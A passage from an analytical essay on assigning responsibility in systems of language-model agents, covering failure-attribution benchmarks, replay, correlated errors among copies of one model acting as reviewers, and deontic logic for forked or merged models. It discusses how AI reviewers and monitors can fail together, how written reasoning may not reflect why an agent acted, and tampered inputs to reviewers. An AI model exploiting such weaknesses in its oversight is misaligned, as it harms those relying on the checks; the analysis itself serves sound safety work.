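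A third option is to use the probability that a competent reviewer would assign given the same input. Friedenberg and Halpern allow such a standard for people too. For example, we don't excuse drunk drivers who sincerely believe that it is safe to drive. Suppose a competent reviewer would think a fault 2% likely given the tampered report and 90% likely given the correct one, and that b expected the others to vote as a did. Then b's blame for approving is 0.02 × 5/8 = 0.0125 if it is judged on the tampered report, and 0.9 × 5/8 = 0.5625 if it should have noticed the tampering and obtained the correct report.

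This standard seems best for assigning blame, because the company can set it in advance without settling whether b has beliefs. Stated probabilities and repeated runs are more useful for finding out what went wrong with b and how to fix it.

### How far the numbers depend on the description

All these numbers depend on which facts the analyst treats as variables, meaning facts that could have been different. In Halpern's example, two voters control blocks of eight and three votes, and both support the winner. If they cannot split their blocks, the voter with three votes has degree 0, because the larger block decides the election alone. If they can, that voter has degree 1/2, because the three votes would matter if the larger block split 4–4. The degree would still be 1/2 if the blocks had 1,000 votes and one vote.

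A similar change can affect reviewers' degrees of responsibility. Suppose five reviewers all approve a release that needs two approvals. Three others would have to switch before reviewer a's vote made the difference, so a has degree 1/4. If the analyst also treats the number of required approvals as a variable, raising it to five is enough to make a's vote decisive. That is only one change, so a's degree doubles to 1/2, even though the vote itself is the same.

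Adding variables can even change whether something is a cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Both throws are causes if the variables record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, but only Suzy's is if they also record whose rock hit the bottle. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that extra variables make a difference when they add a new causal path, as they do here. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) proves that repeatedly adding variables can switch whether something is a cause between yes and no infinitely often. If we consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, however, the answer can change from yes to no but never back. For the five reviewers, this restriction could exclude the alternative in which the company requires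 five approvals, if that would be abnormal.

Halpern sees the dependence on a model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which description of the world is better. That is reasonable when both sides can argue about the description openly, but less reassuring when the company that built the system chooses the variables after an incident. The degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of formula. Halpern calls 1/(k + 1) "naive" and suggests that 1/2ᵏ, or a version that gives variables different weights, may sometimes fit our intuitions better.

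The choice of probabilities matters more for some measures than for others. Suppose reviewer a knows the release is faulty and believes that each of the others will approve with probability p, independently. If blocking costs nothing extra, approving gives the following results:

| p | Blame (Chockler and Halpern) | Blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
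| 0.9 | 0.585 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern's figure changes little over this range, while the other falls to zero as a becomes certain that its colleagues will be careless. The company should therefore choose the measure, the variables and the source of the probabilities before an incident, then check how much the result changes under other reasonable choices. If those choices reverse which of two reviewers ranks higher, the numbers don't justify blaming one more than the other.

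## Finding the responsible agent in the records of language-model systems

The calculations for the three reviewers start from a table of eight profiles. Building such a table requires knowing which agents took part, what each could have done, what every combination of actions would have led to, and which outcomes were acceptable. A real system of language-model agents usually leaves only a log that lists, in order, the messages each agent wrote and the tools it called. Research on automated failure attribution tests how well software can find the responsible agent in such logs.

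### How often software finds the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models then tried to identify both from the log. The best method found the agent in 53.5% of runs, but the step in only 14.2%.

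Scores have since risen. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model map which steps used the results of earlier steps, then trace how suspected errors spread through the map. With the model GLM-5.2, their method finds 72.3% of the agents and 52.7% of the steps. Showing GLM-5.2 the whole log gives 62.5% and 17.9%, so the newer model alone does not explain the gain. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) show the model mainly the steps that link to the final answer. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, they find 69.6% of agents and 46.2% of steps. On LongRCA, a dataset with much longer logs, however, their best result for steps is 23.6%.

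Some datasets contain failures that researchers caused deliberately. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 of them, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the runs in which the error turns success into failure. The label therefore rests on an experiment instead of an annotator's opinion. TraceElephant, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), contains 220 failures that arose without injection, along with the inputs each agent received.

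| Dataset | Failed runs tested | Method | Agents found | Steps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text sample | 300 (89 for agents) | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

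The high scores on injected errors are a poor guide to performance on natural ones. The method of Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, finds 90.9% of the faulty steps on the text runs of *Who&When Pro* but 27.1% on TraceElephant. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, suggest why. In two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, a simple classifier that reads the reasoning one step at a time identifies 95–100% of the injected errors. It never checks a step against the rest of the run, so it must be recognising the wording of injected errors. A company investigating its own faulty release should expect accuracy closer to that on natural failures.

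### When no single correction helps

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) states the rule for decisive steps formally. The rule considers each step separately, replacing the action there with the ideal one and letting all the agents continue under their usual policies. If any replacement turns failure into success, the earliest step where this happens is decisive, and the agent that acted there is responsible.

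Suppose all three reviewers approve without seeing each other's votes. Correcting any one vote leaves two approvals, so K contains none of the votes and the rule selects no reviewer. In profile 2, where only a and b approve, correcting either approval would change the outcome, so K contains both votes. Reviewers a and b also form the only minimal group, but the rule keeps only the earlier vote. These definitions assume that one agent acts at a time, so a log has to list even simultaneous votes in some order. Reviewer b would then avoid responsibility only because its vote was listed second.

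Worse still, if the log also covers the agent that wrote the faulty code, the rule implies that no reviewer is ever responsible for missing the fault. Correcting the code would have prevented the faulty release no matter how the reviewers voted, so the coding step comes first in K.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by looking for the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. They count a run as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching the mistake, so responsibility passes from the coder to the verifier that misses the fault. But their rule also selects one agent. If the log lists the votes in the order a, b, c, failure becomes inevitable at the second approval.

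| Votes of a, b, c | Earliest correction that works | Agent at the point of inevitable failure |
|---|---|---|
| approve, approve, approve | none | b |
| approve, approve, block | a | b |
| approve, block, approve | a | c |
| block, approve, approve | b | c |

The first column of answers covers only the votes and leaves out the coder. The two rules give different answers in every row, though both are reasonable ways to choose where to start debugging. The Shapley division does not depend on the order in which the log lists the votes, because it averages over all orders.

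If the reviewers vote publicly, letting the agents continue after a vote is corrected can change whether that vote counts as decisive. Suppose a votes first and b and c usually copy it. Correcting a's approval would then lead all three to block, so a's vote is decisive even in profile 1. Counterfactual responsibility has a stricter condition, that a had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. It is easier to test what these particular agents would do, but that test makes a's responsibility depend on how readily b and c follow it.

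### Labels that name several agents

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which several agents can be responsible for a failure. A program injects errors into one or more agents of a successful run, and the run enters the dataset if it then fails. Each of the 9,533 labels lists every agent that received an error and the type of error.

This procedure shows that the injected errors together caused the failure, but not that each was necessary. If the program made all three reviewers approve, the label would be a, b and c, although any two approvals would have been enough. To find the minimal groups, the researchers would have to rerun the case with different combinations of the errors removed.

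The labels also do not establish that an agent was to blame. In some runs, the program replaces an agent's correct output with a faulty one, and the label still names that agent. Similarly, when the hidden control turns reviewer c's block into an approval, the fault enters the record at c's step even though c did what it should have done.

Software identifies whole sets of responsible agents less reliably than single agents. When Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on 600 of these runs, it named exactly the right set in 20.7% of them, while a rule that blames every agent did so in only 1.5%. Yet their micro-F1 scores, which give partial credit, were almost equal, at 50.0% for GPT-4.1 and 49.2% for the rule. Micro-F1 therefore barely distinguishes GPT-4.1 from a rule that always blames innocent agents along with the responsible ones. To reduce the risk of blaming innocent agents, *VerifyMAS* (2026)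 instructs the judging model to exclude agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed.

In some cases, there may be no responsible set smaller than the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and holds that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. This description fits Angela and Bob, who had no plan and chose different rescue methods, but not three careless reviewers who each broke an individual obligation.

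Human experts also disagree about which steps were at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently labelled 289 runs, marking as many steps as they wished. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Both can agree that the run failed and still disagree about what the agents ought to have done. The logics avoid this disagreement because the full table of profiles determines which actions are optimal. Without that table, the experts have to judge actions by their own ideas of a good strategy. A written release policy would settle some of these disagreements in advance.

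### Rerunning the system

An annotator who names a decisive step is guessing what would have happened if that step had been corrected. Replay tests the guess by restoring the system at that step, changing the action and letting the run continue. When Chen and colleagues added replay to their attribution software, its accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the decisive step. Removing the agents' inputs and the system description from the records had a larger effect, lowering accuracy for steps from 30% to 17%.

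Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to check the labels themselves. They restarted 47 failed runs of a coding agent from many points, about 331 times per run, and estimated the probability of success at each point. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the estimated probability of success did not fall. Some estimates used as few as 16 restarts on each side of the step, so they could have missed small falls. Still, the models marked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of their 188 answers.

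Shen and colleagues define a step's share of responsibility as

share = fall in the probability of success at that step / probability of success at the start.

In a failed run, the shares add up to 1, and a step that improves the chance of success has a negative share. Their runs each involved a single agent, but we can apply the formula to the reviewers. Suppose they vote in the order a, b, c, and each independently approves with probability 1/2. The chance of holding the release back is 1/2 at the start, 1/4 after a approves and 0 after b approves. The shares of a and b are therefore both 1/2, and c's share is 0 even if it also approves. The Shapley division would give each of the three reviewers 1/3. The formula shows where the system lost its chance of success, which helps someone decide when to intervene, but it assigns no share to an agent whose carelessness came too late to affect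 the outcome.

To find the minimal groups behind three approvals, the company has to change more than one vote at a time. The number of vote combinations it could change grows from seven with three reviewers to over a million with 20. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples steps to measure how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, and estimates Shapley values for steps that interact. The method suits joint approvals, although the paper validates it only on synthetic cases.

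Replay also requires a faithful copy of the original situation. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others produced output that changed from one run to the next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, replaced the language model with a fixed program and saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state with the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, always agreed with each other. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

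The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every divergence. Comparing the seeded copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The company should therefore first replay the vote without changing anything and check that the result matches the log. Exact replay may be impossible if an outside provider hosts the model. The company then needs many runs with and without the change, and can only compare how often the release ships.

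### A miscounted film

Deng and colleagues describe a failure from the Who&When dataset in which the log can be used to trace a wrong answer to one agent's step. The system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table that placed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, an agent called Assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. At step 19, the system answered five films instead of six. The dataset's annotators and the method of Deng and colleagues both attributed the failure to Assistant's step 16.

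The log identifies the agents, and the known answer of six lets us rank the outcomes. That is enough to apply the rule for decisive steps if correcting step 16 would have led to the right count at step 19. This seems likely, and a replay could confirm it.

The log does not show whether a later agent could have rechecked the table, so we cannot tell whether Assistant alone forms a minimal group. If a later agent could have rechecked it, Assistant's mistake did not guarantee the wrong answer, and the minimal group must include that agent too. If the later steps could only pass the number on, Assistant's mistake was enough to guarantee the wrong answer. Counterfactual responsibility also depends on what later agents could do, because Assistant could have guaranteed the right answer only if none of them could change it to a wrong one.

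More logging cannot fully establish what each agent could have done, because a language model can write almost any text. If every possible text counts as an available action, nearly any later agent could have corrected or spoiled the answer, so no earlier agent guaranteed any result. The analyst has to choose a narrower set of actions, such as those the agent's instructions permitted or those that appear in repeated replays. This problem doesn't arise for the reviewers, because the company accepts only two possible votes.

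To judge whether a later agent failed an obligation, we also need to know whether anyone told it to check the count. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator may too readily treat this reasoning as a record of why they acted. Language models that judge failures depend on it. Xu and Gao gave three such models 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The models found 56–59% of the faulty steps, but their accuracy fell by 42–46 percentage points without the agent's written reasoning.

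Reasoning can help locate an error without revealing its origin. In these runs, the error originated in an instruction that the dataset's builders had added to the agent's prompt at one step. In one run, the agent then wrote that a book was ready to be placed, although it had not yet found the book. That sentence marks the faulty step, but it resulted from the added instruction. An investigator who stopped there would blame the agent's judgement and miss the person who changed its prompt.

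A lack of doubt in a model's reasoning is also weak evidence that the model could not recognise a fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues presented models with the same wrong claim, either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to one of the other sources. So even if reviewer b's reasoning never mentions the fault, b may have been able to recognise it, which matters when the company decides whether b has an excuse.

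The company can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact given as the reason. Suppose b writes that it approved the release because the tests passed. The company can restore b's situation and run b many times with the original test report and many times with one in which the tests fail. If b approves equally often with both reports, the test results probably had little to do with its vote. If b approves much less often when the tests fail, the results influence b, although it may still have approved this release for another, unstated reason.

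## Copies of one model that cannot choose independently

If reviewer b's output is deterministic, b votes the same way every time the company reruns it on the same input. Any other reviewer with the same input and the same weights (the numbers learned in training) would also vote that way. Many instances, or running processes, of a model can use the same weights. If reviewers a and b are two such instances, one cannot approve while the other blocks, given the same input. The logics of group obligation exclude this situation by assuming that agents are independent.

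### What the independence axiom requires

Write ◇ for "at some profile". For two agents, the axiom is

if ◇[a]p and ◇[b]q, then ◇([a]p and [b]q).

Under the axiom, if a can see to p and b can see to q, both can happen together. Instances that always make the same choice violate it. Reviewer a can see to it that a blocks, and reviewer b can see to it that b approves, but no profile contains both votes.

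In the models of Tamminga and Hindriks, the axiom holds because every combination of actions counts as a profile. The dominance ranking depends on having all these combinations because it compares an agent's actions while holding everyone else's fixed. The theorem that groups with no common members never have contradictory obligations also depends on them, because its proof combines an optimal action of each group in one profile.

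A constructed example shows how the theorem fails without independence. Two instances, a and b, run on separate machines and receive the same message asking whether to restart. The only ideal result is that a restarts and b keeps running. If we rank their actions using all four combinations, restarting dominates for a and continuing dominates for b. But their outputs always match, so b restarts in every possible combination in which a does. Therefore a ought to see to it that b restarts, while b ought to see to it that b does not.

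Independence also limits how many agents can control an outcome. Van Berkel and Lyon say that an agent controls p if it can see to p and can also see to not-p. Two independent agents cannot both control p, because one could see to p while the other saw to not-p, and p would be both true and false. But when two instances always make the same choice, each can control the same outcome.

### Two reviewers with one output

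Suppose reviewers a and b run on the same weights, receive the same input and give deterministic output, while c is a different model. Then a and b always vote the same way, so only profiles 1, 2, 7 and 8 remain. The faulty release ships in profiles 1 and 2, where a and b approve, and doesn't ship in profiles 7 and 8, where they block, so c's vote never affects the result.

These four profiles assume that the shared vote could go either way, although strictly, fixed weights and a fixed input allow only one vote. If we left out the other vote, nobody could have avoided the outcome, so nobody could be responsible for it. We keep both votes because the company accepts both, and because nobody assessing the shipping rule beforehand knows which one the model will produce.

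If a and b approve, holding a's approval fixed leaves only profiles 1 and 2. The release ships in both, so a's approval alone guarantees that it ships, as does b's. The next table shows the results of Δ, the test for minimal groups, and Γ, the stricter test that at most one group can pass.

| How we treat a and b | Profile 1: Δ | Profile 1: Γ | Profile 2: Δ | Profile 2: Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent agents | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | none | {a, b} | {a, b} |
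| two agents that always match | {a}, {b} | none | {a}, {b} | none |
| one agent, m, with two votes | {m} | {m} | {m} | {m} |

No group satisfies Γ in the middle row because each instance's approval makes the other's redundant. If we count the pair as a single agent m, then m is the only minimal group in both profiles.

If a and b always match, each could have prevented the release, because whenever one blocks it, the other does too. The responsibility gap that arises with independent reviewers therefore becomes diffusion of responsibility. If we count a and b as one agent, m, then m alone is responsible.

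Reviewer a's individual obligation is harder to calculate, because half the profiles in the comparison cannot occur.

| Votes of b and c | If a approves | If a blocks |
|---|---|---|
| both approve | profile 1 | profile 4, impossible |
| b approves, c blocks | profile 2 | profile 6, impossible |
| b blocks, c approves | profile 3, impossible | profile 7 |
| both block | profile 5, impossible | profile 8 |

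No row contains two possible profiles. Blocking was better overall because it was better in the two middle rows, which depend on profiles 3 and 6. The company can still use its shipping rule to work out what would happen in the impossible profiles, and reviewer a then ought to block, as before. But this obligation belongs to a reviewer that could vote differently from b.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

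Decision theorists have long disagreed about the same kind of comparison when asking what to do in a prisoner's dilemma where the other player reasons exactly as you do.

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) describes two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Each can drive aggressively or defensively. The figures below are invented to fit that description and show the value to one of the cars.

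| | Other car aggressive | Other car defensive |
|---|---|---|
| This car aggressive | 1 | 4 |
| This car defensive | 0 | 3 |

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by its effects. One car's choice has no effect on the other's, so each should drive aggressively, which is better whatever the other car does. Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by the outcome expected given that choice. Both cars run the same algorithm, so if one drives defensively, the other will too. Defensive driving therefore yields 3 and aggressive driving yields 1, so each should drive defensively. Functional decision theory gives the same answer because it treats the two choices as logically dependent outputs of one algorithm.

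The evidential argument can also apply to imperfect copies. If the other car matches this one's choice with probability r, the expected value is 3r for defensive driving and r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r for aggressive driving. Defensive driving therefore has the higher expected value when r is above 2/3. Causal decision theory recommends aggressive driving at every value of r.

Conitzer finds some merit in the case for defensive driving but accepts neither evidential nor functional decision theory as it stands. He has argued elsewhere that evidential decision theory can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. His objection to functional decision theory involves a perfect predictor that pays you $100 if it believes you would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone. If you learn of the game only after the predictor has decided not to pay, the theory still requires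 you to cause the disaster, which he finds unacceptable.

The dispute affects how much blame a deserves. Suppose a approves a release it knows is faulty. It is certain that b will vote the same way and believes that c will approve with probability 1/2. The release is then certain to ship. The probability of shipping falls to 1/2 if only a's vote changes, and to 0 if b's vote changes with it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, with no extra cost for blocking, a's blameworthiness is 1/2 on the causal reading and 1 on the reading that links the two votes.

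The theories agree on how the company that deploys the reviewers should choose. Conitzer points out that whoever designs an algorithm for several agents can commit all of them at once, whichever theory is right. The company causes both votes when it chooses the model and the prompt for a and b, so it should evaluate that choice by comparing the outcomes in which the votes match.

### When copies can disagree

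Many deployed models sample their output at random, and two instances may also receive different prompts, so reviewer a may block while b approves. All eight profiles are possible, even if some are unlikely, so the independence axiom holds and the theorems apply. But the axiom only concerns which combinations can occur, and a and b may still make the same mistakes far more often than unrelated reviewers would.

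Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each reviewer approves 10% of faulty releases, and c's errors are independent of the others'. The formula then gives these results for the reviewers:

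| Correlation between a and b | a and b both approve | Faulty release ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.93 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With fully correlated copies, the company runs three reviewers and ships as many faulty releases as it would with one.

The correlations of 0.50 and 0.93 are the ends of a range measured by Zhang and Martinez (2025) in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven open-weight models to accept or reject the same answers ten times each. On the balanced half of their test, ten judgements by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These figures come from a standard formula for the effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of judgements and ρ is the correlation between them. The effective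 number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many times the company asks.

Giving copies different prompts may not make their mistakes much more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that a model solving competition mathematics repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed, and that giving each run a different strategy did not fix this. Discussion can even hide the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), copies debated rough numerical estimates for three rounds, and the spread of their answers fell by 93% while the error they shared hardly changed.

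Using different models reduces the correlation between errors but doesn't remove it. In the same estimation task, errors correlated at 0.906 between two runs of one model and 0.591 between runs of different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models overlapped more, so better reviewers may be less independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

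How much a second model family helps depends on the task. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read the models' internal activations to judge claims. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A second model helped more in Song's (2026) *When Does a Second Model Help?*, an experiment closer to the reviewers' job, which planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. However, Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews, and the second model may have just been a better reviewer.

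Voting can still help when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers had independently written the same missile-launch program and made many of the same mistakes. They used 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have cut the average to below one if failures had been independent.

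The votes of a and b can be correlated over many releases yet independent on any particular release. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of different runs on the same question were almost uncorrelated. Suppose a fifth of faults are difficult, and the shared model has a 50% chance of missing each of these but always catches the rest. On a release with a difficult fault, a and b vote independently. Over all faulty releases, each misses the fault 10% of the time and both miss it 5% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.44.

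So for one past release, Δ and Γ give the same results whether or not the reviewers are correlated. The correlation matters for judging the company's decision to rely on two copies. If the company could see from its records that the copies usually missed the same faults, it had no good reason to treat their agreement as two separate checks.

### Three possible repairs

When a and b can never disagree, the calculation has to change. One option is to keep them as two agents and remove the profiles in which they disagree. This describes the system accurately, but a then counts as seeing to it that b approves, because b approves in every remaining profile in which a does, even though neither vote affects the other. Sergot's example of the onlooker's scream raised the same problem.

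The dominance ranking also needs a new definition. We could hold fixed only the votes that can vary independently of a's, which here means c's vote. Blocking is then better for a however c votes, so a ought to see to it that the release is held back, an obligation no single independent reviewer could have. The revised ranking also gives a sensible result for the two factory owners on the river. If copies of one model ran both factories, only two outcomes would be possible: 200 livelihoods if both polluted and 300 if both produced cleanly. Each copy would therefore be obliged to produce cleanly, whereas under the original ranking an independent owner may do either. But the general theorems about groups no longer apply, and someone would have to prove new ones for each pattern of dependence.

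Counting a and b as one agent restores the theorems, because m and c can vote in any combination. It also removes the contradiction in the restart example. As a single agent, the pair can only restart both machines or neither. No ideal result is available to it, so it has no obligation to restart and none to continue, and the fault lies in sending both instances the same message.

The problem with this repair is that it removes c's obligation to block. Since m's two votes always decide the result, approving and blocking are equally good for c. A careless c would be blameless merely because the company had deployed two copies of another model. The same happens if we keep a and b separate and remove the impossible profiles. If c had no way of knowing about the copies, basing its obligation on its beliefs would avoid this result.

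It is also unclear when to count two instances as one agent. Conitzer uses the term "identity design" for a designer's decision about where one agent ends and the next begins. A car may share its software and the data behind its updates with every other car of its make, yet its owner may expect it to put her safety first and keep her location private. He suggests that the boundaries can differ by aspect, so cars could share all their data but make separate decisions. He also suggests that two parts of a system could count as separate agents if they share no information. By that standard, a and b would be two agents because neither sees the other's vote, although they behave as one agent when they vote.

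Sharing the same weights is not enough to make copies a and b one agent. If someone tampers with b's test report but not a's, their inputs differ, and a may block while b approves. They should then count as two agents for that vote. The company therefore has to check their inputs and settings for each vote.

This repair could be made a matter of degree by using the correlation between models' errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies the formula for effective votes to families of vision-language models, and a large family whose errors are almost perfectly correlated contributes about one vote. For two reviewers, the formula gives 1.33 votes at a correlation of 0.50 and 1.04 at 0.93. These numbers can help decide how many approvals to require, but an obligation needs a definite bearer, which a fractional number of agents cannot be.

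The remaining option is to intervene on one copy alone. In causal models like Chockler and Halpern's, an analyst can set one variable to a new value without changing anything that does not depend on it. Here the votes of a and b both depend on the shared model, but neither depends on the other. We can therefore change a's vote to a block and keep b's approval, even though the two instances would never produce that combination themselves.

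| Profile | Degree for a | Degree for b | Degree for c | Degree for the shared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The degrees for the three votes are the same as for independent reviewers, so c remains responsible for a careless approval in profile 1. The last column is for a change to the shared model's output, which changes both votes. This change would have stopped the release in either profile, so the shared model is the single point of failure.

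The company can carry out this intervention by replacing a's vote after a has cast it and recounting the votes. Because the company acts differently and a does not, the result shows what a's vote contributed but not that a could have voted differently from b. The intervention is therefore the best of the three repairs for tracing each vote's effect, while counting the copies as one agent is better for asking who could have prevented the release.

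## Retrained, forked and merged models

A company can change its models after an obligation arises but before anyone breaks it. Suppose, in the constructed example, that reviewer a agrees on Monday to order one outside security audit by Friday. On Wednesday the company retrains a, forks it, or merges it with another model. By Friday nobody has ordered the audit. To say who broke the obligation, we first have to know whether any model running on Friday had that obligation.

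### How the logic fixes who the agents are

The models of Tamminga and Hindriks start from a finite list of agents, and nothing that happens in a model adds an agent or removes one. Frijters, whose logic gives each obligation a named bearer, makes identity fixed in three ways:

- The same set of agents exists in every possible world.
- Every name is rigid, so it picks out the same agent in every world.
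- If a and b are different agents, then for any agent e, e ought that a and b are different.

The last of these is an axiom, and it means that distinct agents remain distinct in every world where e has met its obligations. The logic also implies the corresponding principle for identity. Since a = a is provable, it is obligatory. If a = b, we can replace the second a with b, so a = b is also obligatory.

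By another axiom, if a has a duty, for each agent, that the agent keep a log, then a has a duty that every agent keep a log. This is valid because the set of agents is constant, so the ideal worlds contain exactly the agents that exist now. If a new fork could appear in an ideal world, the axiom could fail, because a might have a duty concerning each existing agent but none concerning the fork.

The worlds in Frijters's logic are alternatives to one situation, not successive days, so the logic doesn't imply that agents last forever. But anyone who uses "a" for the bearer of an obligation on Monday and again for whatever failed to meet it on Friday has extended the assumption from worlds to times. Frijters leaves open whether constant domains and rigid names are right for deontic logic.

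### What the company does to the weights

Retraining changes a model's weights by training it on more data. The company saves the new weights, stops the processes that run the old ones, and starts processes that run the new ones. The weights in use when reviewer a agreed to order the audit no longer run, though the old file may still exist. Here a′ denotes the retrained reviewer.

A company forks a model a by copying its file, then training the copies on different data or giving them different instructions. This produces two successors, a₁ and a₂, and there is as much reason to identify a with one as with the other.

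Merging combines the parameters of two models into one set. The simplest method averages them position by position, so a weight that is 0.2 in a and 0.6 in b becomes 0.4 in the merged model, m. Another method takes the model both were trained from and adds both sets of changes to it. If the weight was 0.1 in that model, a's training added 0.1 and b's added 0.5, so m gets 0.7. Both methods require networks with the same layout. They do not average the models' behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. In principle, m could approve a release that both a and b would have blocked.

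Retraining, forking or merging a model does not transfer its duties. What agent a agreed to do is normally recorded in a log or in the text it receives, not in its weights. If the company starts a′ without that text, a′ cannot know about the audit and has a good excuse for not ordering it. Averaging the weights of a and b does not combine their logs either.

### Three ways to divide a duty between forks

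Before the fork, a ought to see to it that a orders an audit. Afterwards, the duty can fall on each successor, on one of them, or on both jointly. With (x)p again meaning "x ought to see to it that p", these are three different formulas:

- **Each:** (a₁)(a₁ orders) and (a₂)(a₂ orders).
- **One:** (a₁)(a₁ orders), with no such duty for a₂.
- **Jointly:** (a₁, a₂)(exactly one of them orders).

| Who orders an audit | In breach if each must order | In breach if only a₁ must order | In breach if they must jointly place one order |
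|---|---|---|---|
| both | nobody | nobody | the pair |
| only a₁ | a₂ | nobody | nobody |
| only a₂ | a₁ | a₁ | nobody |
| neither | a₁ and a₂ | a₁ | the pair |

The joint version is closest to the original agreement, which was for one audit, but it does not specify which fork should order it. Neither ordering nor not ordering dominates for either fork, just as neither method dominates for Angela or Bob in the rescue that works only if they use different methods. If neither fork orders the audit, the pair is in breach but neither fork is individually, which leaves a responsibility gap. Forks that still always make the same choice cannot place exactly one order.

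A closed plan under which a₁ orders and a₂ does not would solve the problem, provided the forks can make different choices. The company could also assign the duty to a₁. Saying that one of the forks has the duty, without saying which, would not help. Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, rejects a similar definition, on which a group has an obligation if some member has it, because it leaves unclear who is responsible when nobody fulfils it.

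### Why merging is not an identity

Suppose the company has assigned a to customer k, who needs the next release held back on Friday, and b to customer l, who needs it shipped that day. Let p be "the release is held back on Friday". Then a has an obligation that p, and b has an obligation that not-p.

The two obligations cannot both be met, but in Frijters's logic they are consistent. Each agent has its own set of worlds in which it has met its obligations, so p can be true throughout a's set and false throughout b's. (The dominance theory rules out such a conflict between separate agents under a single moral code, but here two contracts supply two standards.)

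On Wednesday the company merges a and b. If we record this as a = b, a contradiction follows:

1. a ought that p.
2. b ought that not-p.
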